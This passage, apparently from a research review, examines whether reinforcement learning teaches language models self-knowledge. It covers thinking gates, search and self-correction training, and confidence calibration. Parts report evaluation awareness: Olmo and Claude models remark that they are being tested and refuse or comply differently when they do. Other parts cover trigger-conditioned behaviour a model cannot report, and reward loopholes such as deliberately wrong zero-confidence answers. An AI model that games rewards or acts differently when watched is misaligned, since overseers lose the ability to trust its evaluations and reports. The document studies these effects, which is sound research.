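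They hypothesize that the base model already represents the concept and that fine-tuning moves the activations toward it. This would explain why the model both takes risks and describes itself as risky. If "risky" and "safe" were equally likely beforehand, choosing between them would take only one bit, however many numbers the vector contains.

Training doesn't always return to a single stored direction. When Wang and colleagues repeatedly trained the model to recognize a function by a code name, the resulting vectors pointed in quite different directions, although they might lead later layers to the same concept. Bozoukov and colleagues also found almost no overlap between the vectors for risk and for insecure code. A vector for one produced matching self-descriptions for the other only 10% to 22% of the time. Training therefore seems to select a separate vector for each trait rather than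 switch on a general faculty of self-description.

The most important failure here involves conditional behavior. Wang and colleagues trained a model to take risks only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. The model learned to do this almost perfectly but couldn't report that it had a trigger, and it did worse than the original model on questions about the trigger. Betley and colleagues had obtained better results on the same kind of test. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) also describes self-reports as weaker when a behavior depends on a trigger. Coarse self-knowledge is conditional in the same way, because the model has to be cautious about geometry but not algebra.

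Reliability also differs from a preference for risk. A vector that makes a model choose risky options can make "I am risky" true. But "I often fail at geometry" is useful only if the model already does, and a model that adopted the persona of someone bad at geometry might even get worse at it.

### From examples to rewards

All the experiments on self-description above used supervised fine-tuning, in which every example showed the desired behavior. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models to be broadly harmful and then fine-tuned them again to reverse the change. The models rated themselves as more harmful after the first step than before it or after the reversal. This suggests that a model's self-description can change when its behavior does, but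 this training did not use rewards either.

Agarwal (2026), in *Do Language Models Know Their Own Constraints?*, trained two versions of Llama 3.1 8B to write recipes without five banned ingredients, one on examples with supervised fine-tuning and the other on rewards with GRPO. He then tested whether the model could report the constraint. Training on rewards did more damage to this ability. A reward that penalized every mention of a banned ingredient taught the model to avoid the words in any context, instead of a rule about its own recipes. Another reward, designed to teach the difference between its own recipes and other people's, led the model to include the ingredients in both. This is one small experiment, but it shows that a reward can produce the desired behavior without a matching self-description.

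Self-reports may also become more accurate because the model's behavior changes. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes models that researchers fine-tuned to predict their own behavior. The models' self-reports became more accurate, but so did predictions based only on the average behavior of other models. Fine-tuning had made the models more typical, so a generic description fitted them better. The improvement in self-reports would be evidence of self-knowledge only if it exceeded the improvement in those average-based predictions.

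### More remarks about being tested in Olmo 3

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, and the UK AI Security Institute compared two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, Olmo 3 and Olmo 3.1. Both have the same starting model and training data, but Olmo 3.1 had about three more weeks of reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Olmo 3.1 mentioned in its reasoning about twice as often as Olmo 3 that it might be under evaluation.

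Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026), in *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3*, followed these remarks through the stages of training. They gave each saved version of the model the same 444 harmful or adversarial requests, eight times each, and had another language model look for the remarks:

- At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the coherent chains of reasoning contained one.
- During supervised fine-tuning, the rate was much higher.
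- After preference training, it had dropped sharply.
- Over ten checkpoints of reinforcement learning, it rose again, by about 1.5 times on average and by 2 to 2.5 times on the benchmark with the most realistic prompts.

The model could have learned to write such remarks from the supervised examples, where 21% of the responses to 6,735 safety prompts contained one. The answers that preference training favored contained fewer (8%), which Bharadwaj and Kirk suggest is why the rate fell. A reader commenting on *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* objected that the rejected answers contained fewer still (1.6%), so training on the difference should have raised the rate, and the drop remains unexplained.

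The later rise could mean either that the model got better at recognizing tests or that it made the remark more often on all prompts, because all 444 prompts came from tests. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied the same family of models and included real user conversations. A probe could already distinguish these from test prompts in the base model, and it did so better after supervised fine-tuning, with little change after that. The probe's direction stayed almost the same between the later stages, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.998 (1 means identical). The share of the 32-billion-parameter model's answers with at least a weak sign of evaluation awareness rose from 3.8% after preference training to 6.1% in the final reasoning model, without a matching improvement in how well the probe distinguished tests from real conversations.

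From prompt to prompt, the probe's score and the remarks were barely related, with correlations below 0.19, so the remarks are not simply a verbal report of this internal signal. Moving the activations toward the "evaluation" side produced more remarks, but in the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model the average rose by only about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 3.

The model may also make the remark more often because its reasoning gets longer. If every thousand tokens of reasoning has the same small chance of containing the remark, a model that reasons for twice as long will make it nearly twice as often. Counting remarks per thousand tokens would test this. Bharadwaj and Kirk found that the rates on their five benchmarks rose and fell together during training, which fits a general tendency better than a growing ability to spot particular tests.

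The rise also fits selection in a simple sense, because the model could already write the remarks and training on rewards made them more likely. Doubling a probability adds one to its base-2 logarithm, so this change takes about one bit. It isn't clear why training on rewards had this effect. The remarks may have helped the model succeed, or they may have been part of a careful style that helped it succeed. Olmo's developers haven't released the rollouts from this stage, so Bharadwaj and Kirk couldn't check whether rollouts with remarks received higher rewards.

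On this evidence, rewards probably strengthened something the model had learned from examples, and there is little sign of new self-knowledge. The remarks also concern the model's situation rather than its reliability. Reports about other models suggest that training can also teach a model to recognize particular tests. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, an overview posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that on one set of artificial scenarios, the rate of remarks about testing by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20% to 80% over post-training. These scenarios closely resembled ones that Anthropic had used in training.

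Models decide differently when they remark that they are being tested, though not always in the same direction. Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute found that answers containing such a remark refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* separates two kinds of remark by another model, Qwen3-32B. The model complied 24 to 46 points more often when it wrote that the user was testing its ability to follow instructions than when it wrote that the user was testing its boundaries. How the model describes the test may therefore matter more than whether it mentions one.

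## Learning when to think longer, check or ask for help

The experiments on self-description used training examples. A more direct test of rewards gives a model two ways to answer, one of which uses more resources, then scores the result and deducts a penalty if the model used that one. The best rule for choosing between them depends on how often that particular model succeeds with each. If sparse rewards can build coarse self-knowledge, this kind of training should show it.

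### One choice at the start of each answer

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before their solution, even for easy problems. In *AdaptThink*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained two such models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, to skip the chain of thought when it isn't worthwhile. The model chooses with its first token. If that token closes the thinking section, the model goes straight to its solution, and otherwise it writes a chain of thought first.

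For each problem x, the procedure samples 16 answers from the starting model and records their pass rate, p_ref. During training, an answer y gets the advantage

A(x, y) = δ · s(y) + R(x, y) − p_ref(x)

where s is 1 if the answer skips thinking and 0 if not, R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and δ is a bonus for skipping, set to 0.05 in the main experiments. The bonus works as a price on thinking. Since p_ref is the same for both choices, skipping has the higher average advantage when

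p_think − p_skip < δ

where p_think and p_skip are the current model's pass rates with and without thinking. As in the earlier example of direct answers and programs, training can push two models in opposite directions on the same problem: toward skipping if thinking raises the pass rate from 92% to 95%, and toward thinking if it raises it from 40% to 80%.

A problem that the model fails whether or not it thinks longer has a gap of zero, so the model should also skip the extra thinking there. The best gate therefore doesn't simply assign more thinking to harder problems. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) similarly distinguishes recognizing that a problem is difficult from deciding whether further work is likely to help. It finds that models also tend to reason longer on problems that take people longer, so a link between difficulty and effort is weak evidence of self-knowledge.

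The starting models almost never skip thinking, so training has almost no direct answers to reinforce. Zhang and colleagues therefore force half of the rollouts to skip thinking and half to think, and reweight the update to correct for this. With ordinary GRPO, which doesn't force the choice, the model never learned to skip thinking.

### What AdaptThink learned

Both models trained on about 40,000 maths problems. The table shows their results on GSM8K, 500 problems from MATH, and the much harder AIME 2024.

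| Model and test | Accuracy before, always thinking | Accuracy before, never thinking | Accuracy after training | Average tokens, always thinking → after training | Share of answers that skip thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 79.0% | 69.8% | 83.1% | 978 → 480 | 86.9% |
| 1.5B, MATH | 80.6% | 67.2% | 82.0% | 4,887 → 1,782 | 76.8% |
| 1.5B, AIME | 29.4% | 14.0% | 31.0% | 12,073 → 6,679 | 40.4% |
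| 7B, GSM8K | 87.9% | 85.1% | 91.0% | 682 → 309 | 99.6% |
| 7B, MATH | 90.2% | 80.6% | 92.0% | 3,674 → 1,875 | 76.6% |
| 7B, AIME | 53.5% | 24.2% | 55.6% | 10,306 → 8,599 | 6.3% |

Both models became slightly more accurate on every test while writing 17% to 64% fewer tokens. The share of answers given without thinking also fell across the five difficulty levels in MATH.

If the 1.5B model had skipped thinking on a random 76.8% of the MATH problems, with answers no better than before training, it would have scored about 70%, but it scored 82%. The extra 12 points come both from choosing which problems to think about and from better answers, because training updated every token of an answer as well as the first.

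Zhang and colleagues also tried to teach the choice with supervised training. They compared the starting model's pass rates on each problem with and without thinking, then fine-tuned the model on correct answers from the better mode. The 1.5B model then skipped thinking on 9% of GSM8K, 33% of MATH and 21% of AIME, and its average accuracy fell by 5 points. The 7B model chose more sensibly, skipping thinking on 67%, 65% and 10%, but it also lost accuracy. The supervised examples also reflected the model's own pass rates, so including that information in the training data wasn't enough. Unlike those examples, Zhang and colleagues' rewards followed the model as it changed, but they also included a bonus for skipping.

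The best setting shifts as the model changes. Before training, thinking added 9 points to the 1.5B model's GSM8K score, more than the 5-point bonus for skipping it. Yet after training, the model skipped thinking on most of GSM8K, and on 70% even in a run with no bonus. Its answers without thinking had probably improved enough to make thinking unnecessary.

### A price that applies only to right answers

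Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, offer the same choice with a different price. They first fine-tune a model on pairs of long and short answers written by two other models, each starting with a special token that names its style. In reinforcement learning, a right short answer then earns 1, a right long answer earns 1 − γ, and any wrong answer earns −1. If p_short and p_long are the pass rates in the two modes, the short mode earns more on average when

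p_short > (1 − γ/2) · p_long

Suppose γ is 0.5, so that short answers need at least 75% of the long answers' pass rate. If short answers pass 1% of the time on a problem and long answers pass 4%, this rule favors thinking, while AdaptThink's rule favors skipping it because the 3-point gap is below 5 points.

Fang and colleagues trained the same 1.5B starting model as Zhang and colleagues, on the same collection of problems.

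| Test | Accuracy before → after | Average tokens before → after | Share of answers with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 83.5% → 84.2% | 1,919 → 624 | 13.3% |
| Minerva Algebra | 95.8% → 94.6% | 3,029 → 1,144 | 25.9% |
| MATH | 86.1% → 81.8% | 5,675 → 2,555 | 51.6% |
| AIME | 28.0% → 27.3% | 18,063 → 7,099 | 100% |

This model thought about every AIME problem, whereas AdaptThink's 1.5B model skipped thinking on 40% of its AIME answers. The methods differ in how strongly training discourages thinking, which may explain this, since most AIME attempts fail with or without thinking. But they also prepare the model differently and allow different answer lengths. How much a model thinks on hard problems therefore depends on how strongly training discourages thinking, as well as on the model's ability. Saved tokens are a poor measure of the gate, because this model wrote 61% fewer tokens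 on AIME even though it always chose to think.

### How a gate collapses

With ordinary GRPO, Fang and colleagues' model almost stopped thinking within 120 updates, on both easy and hard problems. That version of GRPO divides each token's share of the update by the length of the answer. If a short answer has 1,000 tokens and a long one has 6,000, the token that chooses thinking gets one sixth of the weight of the token that chooses a short answer. They fixed this by giving the choice token a constant weight. The share of long answers then rose, because thinking was more accurate, and later fell as short answers improved.

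A larger weight makes the gate learn faster, but the model may assign a problem to the long mode before its short answers have had time to improve. Fang and colleagues warn that training would then reduce to sorting problems by the model's initial accuracy.

Collapse is a more general problem, according to *Learning When to Think* (2026). A mode with a small advantage in reward becomes more common, so training reinforces it more often, until the other mode disappears. Only policies that always use one mode are stable. This is the uniform habit that the earlier arithmetic of checking predicted, and it leaves no rollouts to show where the other mode would have been better.

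A model can also choose to answer directly and then reason at length inside the answer, which makes the choice meaningless, as *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (2026) describes. Limiting the length of direct answers prevents this, but a single limit is too strict for hard problems, so the paper sets one for each problem from the solution part of the model's longer answers. In Zhang and colleagues' 7B model, words such as "Wait" appeared in 4.2% of direct answers, up from 0.9% before training, so such reasoning wasn't a large part of their result.

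### Training nothing but the gate

In *Efficiently Learning To Reason or Not to Reason*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) come closer to isolating the decision by applying the reward only to the token that chooses between thinking and answering directly. The rest of the rollout is used only to check whether the choice led to a right answer. They report that this takes about 2% of the training compute of earlier methods, and that a gate trained on maths also adapts to science and programming problems.

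The method has two stages:

1. The model writes answers in both modes. The researchers keep the right ones and fine-tune the model on a random selection from each mode.
2. For each problem, the model writes n answers, half in each mode. Every direct answer earns (1 + 1/n) times the number of right direct answers, and every longer answer earns the number of right longer answers. The procedure then standardizes the rewards within each mode across all the problems in a batch, and updates only the choice.

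With eight answers, the factor for direct answers is 1.125, but it doesn't penalize thinking because the standardization cancels it. Multiplying all the direct answers' rewards by 1.125 also multiplies their average and spread by 1.125. Roughly, the update favors answering directly on problems where direct answers do better relative to their usual level than longer answers do relative to theirs. Developers can then choose how often the model thinks by moving a threshold on the probability of the first token.

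The gate already contains useful information before the second stage. Kim and colleagues tested a 1.5B model on the 500 MATH problems after fine-tuning, using thresholds on its probability of answering directly:

| Threshold | Problems answered directly | Accuracy on these | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, always thinks | 0 | – | 83.6% |
| 0.75 | 62 | 93.6% | 83.8% |
| 0.70 | 155 | 89.7% | 82.2% |

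With the lower threshold, the model skipped thinking on 31% of the problems and lost 1.4 points of accuracy. It had not yet received rewards for its choices, but the direct answers in its training data came only from problems it had solved directly, so those examples could have taught it which problems suit a direct answer.

### Does the gate follow the model or the problem?

A gate that assigns more thinking to harder problems could be relying only on visible signs of difficulty, such as a problem's length or the mention of a contest. Most published analyses can't distinguish this from self-knowledge. For example, *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) describes a model that skips thinking on up to 77.6% of the MATH problems and thinks more on AIME. Its direct answers are right more often than its longer ones. The paper presents this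 as evidence that the model chooses well, but a gate that used only visible difficulty to send easy problems to the direct mode would produce the same pattern.

AdaptThink's two models offer a better comparison because they were tested on the same AIME problems. Thinking added 15.4 points to the 1.5B model's accuracy and 29.3 points to the 7B model's. After training, the smaller model skipped thinking on 40.4% of its answers and the larger one on 6.3%. The model that gained more from thinking used it more often, and visible difficulty alone can't explain that difference. But the smaller model may have had a less precise gate, since its skipping rate varied less between tests. Zhang and colleagues also stopped the two runs at different points, and AIME has only 30 problems.

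A gate can use visible difficulty and still contain some self-knowledge. Suppose a model sorts problems into five levels of difficulty that would be the same for any model. It only has to learn from rewards at which level to start thinking longer. There are six possible cut-offs, so this takes at most 2.6 bits. The right cut-off depends on the model's own pass rates, so learning it gives the model a very coarse self-model. This self-model would miss any kind of problem that is unusually hard for this model.

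To test whether a gate has learned more than which problems are hard for models in general, researchers could train the same model twice on the same problems. One run would base the gate's rewards on the model's own pass rates, and the other on the pass rates of a different model with similar overall accuracy. Researchers would then test both gates on new problems where the best choice differs between the two models. If both gates worked equally well for the first model, the training taught them only which problems are hard for both models.

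Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Fang and colleagues ran this control. It would be easy to run with Kim and colleagues' method, because the reward depends on only two counts per problem, which researchers could replace with another model's counts.

The closest comparison in *Thinkless* is between its trained gate and a router, a separate language model that rates each problem's difficulty and sends it to either a reasoning model or an ordinary one. The router sent only 47% of AIME problems to the reasoning model and scored 17%, while the trained gate scored 27%. On GSM8K, the router scored higher than the gate (86% against 84%) and used fewer tokens. The two systems used different models to write the answers, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of self-knowledge.

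### Learning when to search

Searching for information is a similar choice. In *Efficient Agentic Reinforcement Learning with On-Policy Intrinsic Knowledge Boundary Enhancement* (2026), a model writes a query and receives the three most relevant of about 21 million Wikipedia entries. Whether it should search depends on whether it has already learned the fact it needs, which varies between models with different training data.

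As with unpenalized checks, a model rewarded only for right answers has little reason to skip a search. *AdaSearch* (2025) tested Search-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, and found that it searched on every question. Its score for recognizing when it could answer without a search was therefore zero. A model trained without a search tool did better at this decision but gave fewer right answers, because it lacked some of the facts.

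*SAAS* (2026) adds a search penalty that depends on the current model. For each question, the model writes one group of answers with search disabled and another with search enabled. Comparing the groups shows whether this model needs to search and, if so, how much searching is enough. The reward then penalizes searches on questions the model can answer without them, and repeated searches after it has found enough information.

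During training, the model may learn facts that it once had to look up, or learn to find them with fewer searches. *SAAS* therefore repeats the comparison with the current model throughout training, and reports worse results without this step. This supports giving the gate up-to-date information about the model, but doesn't show how much of the benefit is specific to this model. Replacing the information with another model's results would test that. A gate could still do well by searching for anything obscure, much as the "unknown entity" features in Gemma might track how famous a name is.

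### Learning when to revise an answer

Checking is harder to train than skipping or searching, because a revision can turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini models solve a problem, then told them there might be an error and asked them to correct it if so. The models got no hint about whether the first answer was right.

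The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH. "STaR" means supervised training on the model's own successful corrections, and "Pairs" means training on wrong answers matched with right ones. SCoRe is the method Kumar and colleagues propose.

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong → right | Right → wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
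| Pairs | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pairs, plus examples of leaving right answers alone | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

The untrained model revised too readily, and STaR made this worse because every example in its training data showed a successful correction. After examples in which a correct answer was left unchanged were added, the model trained on pairs revised too little, and it neither fixed nor spoiled any answers.

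Ordinary reinforcement learning also led the model to stop revising. The first and second attempts both became more accurate, but the difference between them didn't grow. Kumar and colleagues point out that on the training problems, the model can earn the reward for the final answer equally well by learning to fix its mistakes or by learning to give its best answer immediately and repeat it.

SCoRe makes repeating the answer less attractive in two stages. It first trains the second attempt while a penalty keeps the first attempt close to the original model's, so the model still has mistakes to practice on. It then trains both attempts and adds a bonus for progress to the second attempt's reward:

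second reward = r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. If α is 2, fixing a wrong answer earns 3, keeping a right one earns 1, staying wrong earns 0, and changing a right answer to a wrong one earns −2. With r₁ added for the first attempt, the total is 3 for wrong-then-right and 2 for right-then-right. When α is above 1, the formula could therefore encourage the model to get the first attempt wrong deliberately. First-attempt accuracy rose from 52.6% to 60%, so this doesn't seem to have happened.

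Before training, the model's second attempt scored 11.2 points lower than its first. After training, it scored 4.4 points higher. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 came from fixing more wrong answers. The model had mostly learned when to leave an answer alone, but it still made revisions, fixing 14.5% of its wrong answers and spoiling about 2% of its right ones. The gain between attempts was only 2.2 points without the first stage and 2.6 without the bonus.

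Two other results suggest that the model has to be trained on its own current mistakes. As training on pairs continued, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of answers from the starting model but worse at correcting its own new answers. In programming, training on pairs was almost as good as SCoRe for repairing faulty programs written by another model, PaLM 2 (59.8% against 60.6%). But when the models revised their own programs, SCoRe gained 12.2 points between attempts, while the model trained on pairs lost 1.8.

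The PaLM 2 programs were all faulty, so that test didn't require the model to decide whether to revise. A clearer test of self-knowledge would give the model a set of its own right and wrong answers and an equally accurate set from another model, then compare how often it spoils right answers and fixes wrong ones in each set. Kumar and colleagues don't report such a test, so SCoRe may have taught the model to recognize errors in anyone's work.

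### When to use skills the base model already has

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, ask whether reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use skills it already has. If so, the change would be much smaller than learning the skills themselves. They built hybrids of a base model and the reasoning model trained from it:

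1. They sorted the sentences in the reasoning model's output into 5 to 15 categories, such as checking a result or setting a subgoal, using a small sparse autoencoder.
2. For each category, they trained a steering vector that pushes the base model toward that kind of step.
3. They ran both models together. Where the two predicted the same next token, the hybrid wrote it. Where they disagreed, the reasoning model's activations selected a category, and the hybrid added that category's vector to the base model.

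The base model's weights stayed the same throughout. The next table covers four pairs in which the reasoning model was trained only by reinforcement learning.

| Size | GSM8K: base / hybrid / reasoning | Gap closed | MATH: base / hybrid / reasoning | Gap closed | Tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 25.0 / 43.2 / 47.0% | 83% | 27.3 / 36.2 / 36.6% | 95% | 6–7% |
| 1.5B | 51.9 / 68.1 / 74.7% | 71% | 39.1 / 55.2 / 58.6% | 83% | 5–9% |
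| 7B | 71.5 / 90.7 / 93.4% | 88% | 63.9 / 75.7 / 87.6% | 50% | 6–7% |
| 32B | 69.5 / 95.5 / 97.2% | 94% | 61.1 / 81.8 / 95.8% | 60% | 12% |

With a third test included, the hybrids closed about 76% of the gap on average. For four models trained on another model's reasoning, the hybrids closed only 11%, even though they steered more of their tokens. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches when to use existing skills, while training on another model's reasoning also changes the skills. They acknowledge that the vectors may have captured poorly what the second group learned.

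The timing and choice of steps did matter. On the 1.5B and 32B pairs, choosing categories at random reduced the share of the gap closed from about 77% to between 20% and 28%. Steering at random positions widened the gap by 8% for the smaller model and closed 28% of it for the larger.

However, for the two largest models, about half of the gap on competition problems remained, so they may have learned more than timing. Some of the gap may also have little to do with reasoning. The 32B base model scored lower than the 7B one on both tests, perhaps because it was worse at presenting or finishing its answers, a problem that steering could fix fairly easily.

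The hybrid also doesn't show that knowing when to reason takes few bits, because it runs the whole reasoning model as it writes. In a 1,000-token answer with 60 steered tokens, specifying their positions can take about 330 bits, and choosing one of 15 categories for each can take another 230. A three-digit answer takes only about 10 bits, so sparsity alone can't rule out that the steering supplies the answers, although Venhoff and colleagues argue that steering this sparse can't contain enough information to do so.

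The experiment also doesn't show that the timing depends on the model's own reliability, because the controls used random categories, vectors and positions. A more informative control would take the timing from a different reasoning model of similar ability. If that timing worked equally well, the original model would have learned when a problem needs a check, rather than when its own work needs one.

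Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, studied one of these skills, backtracking, in which a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. They gave 300 reasoning texts to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, averaged its activations 8 to 13 tokens before each point of backtracking, and subtracted its overall average to get a direction. Adding this direction to a reasoning model trained from the same base made it write words such as "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the base model did not. The base model therefore already had the representation, and later training connected it to backtracking.

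This looks like the small connection between a signal and an action from the previous section, but two numbers would probably not be enough to make it. The direction was active in much of the text, including places where the model didn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracked without it. Ward and colleagues suspect that several signals work together. They studied only one reasoning model, which had learned from another model's reasoning rather than from rewards, so their result shows that training can reuse an existing signal but not that sparse rewards would do so. They also didn't test whether the direction was stronger when the model had made a mistake, as a gate based on the model's own reliability would require.

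## Learning to state confidence or decline to answer

Besides deciding how much work to put into an answer, a model can decide whether to answer, or give a probability that its answer is right. Both choices call for an estimate of its own reliability, and whether that estimate increases the model's reward depends on the reward rule.

### When guessing pays

Suppose a model's best answer to a question is right with probability p. A plain reward gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". Answering earns p on average and declining earns 0, so any guess with a chance of being right beats declining. The model can therefore maximize its reward by answering every question, and knowing p doesn't increase that reward.

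Now let each wrong answer cost t. Answering earns p − (1 − p)t on average, so the model should answer only if

p > t/(1 + t)

A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, a penalty of 3 at 75%, and a penalty of 9 at 90%. Terven and colleagues used the same rule on a different scale. The best decision now depends on the model's reliability, so self-knowledge can raise the reward.

According to *TruthRL*'s summary, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this case against training for accuracy alone. Schulman blamed demonstrations that teach a model to answer when it doesn't know, but this argument also applies to a model trained only on its own outputs. If it is right, ordinary reinforcement learning should make "I don't know" disappear.

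### The hallucination tax

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, then gave them problems that OpenAI's o3-mini had made unanswerable by removing or blurring essential information. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer. After training, every model's refusal rate on these problems had fallen to 2% or less.

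Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones and rewarded only refusals on them. Three of the models now refused 73% to 90% of the unanswerable test problems, though the smallest still refused only 1%. The three also refused 70% to 99% of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. But accuracy on ordinary problems fell by up to 5 points on GSM8K and by 3 to 10 points on a set of 40 contest problems.

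On answerable problems, a refusal still earned nothing. The best policy is therefore to refuse when the problem is more likely to be unanswerable than the model's own answer is to be right. Only the second probability depends on the model, since the first is a property of the question. The recovery shows that rewards can restore a gate, but it gives little evidence about whether the gate follows this model's weaknesses. Some of the rewards were also wrong. Two of the researchers checked 300 of o3-mini's changes and found that about 13% had not produced a valid unanswerable problem.

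### Scoring a stated confidence

A stated probability is more flexible than a refusal, because a user can apply any threshold to it later. To train one, the grader needs a *proper scoring rule*, which gives the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probability. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the stated confidence q and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better, and the expected score is

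p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is zero only when q equals p. If an answer is right 70% of the time, stating 0.7 gives an expected penalty of 0.21, stating 0.5 gives 0.25, and stating 1 gives 0.30.

The second term creates a loophole. It is zero for an answer that is certain to be wrong, so a model that trains on the Brier score alone can get a perfect score by giving bad answers with zero confidence. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tried this, and the model's accuracy fell to zero. Their own method, RLCR, adds a reward for being right:

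R = outcome − (q − outcome)²

If the model honestly reports its confidence as p, the chance that its answer is right, its average reward is p − p(1 − p), which is p². The average reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer.

This doesn't work for every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score subtracts −ln of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. With the same reward of 1 for a right answer, an honest answer with a 20% chance of being right scores −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong one with zero confidence scores 0. The honest answer scores higher only when its chance of being right is above about 65%. In a toy task with five options and very little evidence, a model that Damani and colleagues trained this way gave an invalid answer with zero confidence almost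 every time. On real questions this didn't happen, but the model trained with the logarithmic score was slightly less accurate than the one trained with the Brier score (59.5% against 62.1%).

### What the Brier reward changed

In their main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, which included both necessary paragraphs for a third of the questions, one for another third, and neither for the rest. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of what might be wrong, and stated a confidence between 0 and 1.

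The table compares the result with a model trained on right-or-wrong rewards. In each cell, the first figure is for HotpotQA questions given with both paragraphs needed to answer them, and the second is the average for six other datasets on trivia, maths, science and common sense. *Calibration error* is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting answers into ten confidence bands. AUROC again measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones.

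| Source of the confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.53 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.41 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated confidence | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.37 / 0.46 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.46 |
| Same model, probability of its answer's tokens | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.36 / 0.42 | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.36 / 0.42 |
| Same model, separate trained classifier | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.07 / 0.24 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.27 |
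| RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.03 / 0.21 | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.21 / 0.21 |

RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 with almost no loss of accuracy. Most of this improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's error was only 0.09, whereas asking the baseline model to write an analysis reduced its error only to 0.34.

### How much a constant would achieve

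A model's calibration can improve without its confidence scores getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If a model lowers every confidence by 30 points, its calibration may improve a great deal, but its AUROC stays the same because the ranking of its answers hasn't changed.

The figures for the right-or-wrong model are what we would expect from a model that always claims to be certain. At 63% accuracy, constant certainty gives a Brier score and a calibration error of 0.37, and an AUROC of 0.50. A model with RLCR's accuracy that stated 62% confidence every time would have a calibration error of about zero and a Brier score of about 0.24. RLCR scored 0.21, so stating the same confidence every time could account for about 0.13 of the 0.16 improvement in Brier score. Only the remaining 0.03 requires distinguishing between answers.

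The constant was chosen with hindsight, however. Two thirds of the training questions lacked a necessary paragraph, so the model's success rate in training was probably well below 62%. To be well calibrated on complete questions, the model must have stated higher confidence on them than on incomplete ones, which is a coarse distinction between two kinds of task. Any model would do worse with paragraphs missing, so the distinction mostly reflects difficulty that all models share.

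RLCR's AUROC of 0.69 shows that it also discriminated among the complete questions, but the Brier reward may mainly have taught the model to report information it already had. In the model trained on right-or-wrong rewards, the answers' token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, even though the model's stated confidence was useless.

RLCR's results on HotpotQA were weaker with two other models. With OLMo-2-7B, its Brier score of 0.24 was no better than giving every answer the same confidence would achieve. With Qwen3-8B, its score was 0.28, worse than the 0.24 a constant confidence would get.

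The evidence that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones is stronger on the six new datasets. A constant confidence equal to each model's HotpotQA accuracy would have an average Brier score there of 0.25 for Qwen2.5, 0.26 for OLMo and 0.23 for Qwen3, while RLCR did better, with 0.21, 0.22 and 0.17. RLCR also had a higher AUROC than training with right-or-wrong rewards for all three models. Even so, Qwen2.5's calibration error was 0.21, so its confidence was typically about 21 points off. Its confidence in incompatible answers to the same question often added up to more than 100%.

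Training on 15,000 maths problems transferred less well. The AUROC was 0.67 on maths and 0.60 on other subjects, while a separate classifier reached 0.78 on maths. Adding a short supervised stage first, using 500 analyses written by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, raised the AUROC to 0.78 on maths and 0.66 on other subjects. But accuracy on other subjects dropped from 51% to 44%, mostly because the model put stray numbers in its answers. Adding one line to the prompt brought accuracy back to 50%.

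### A separate score for declining

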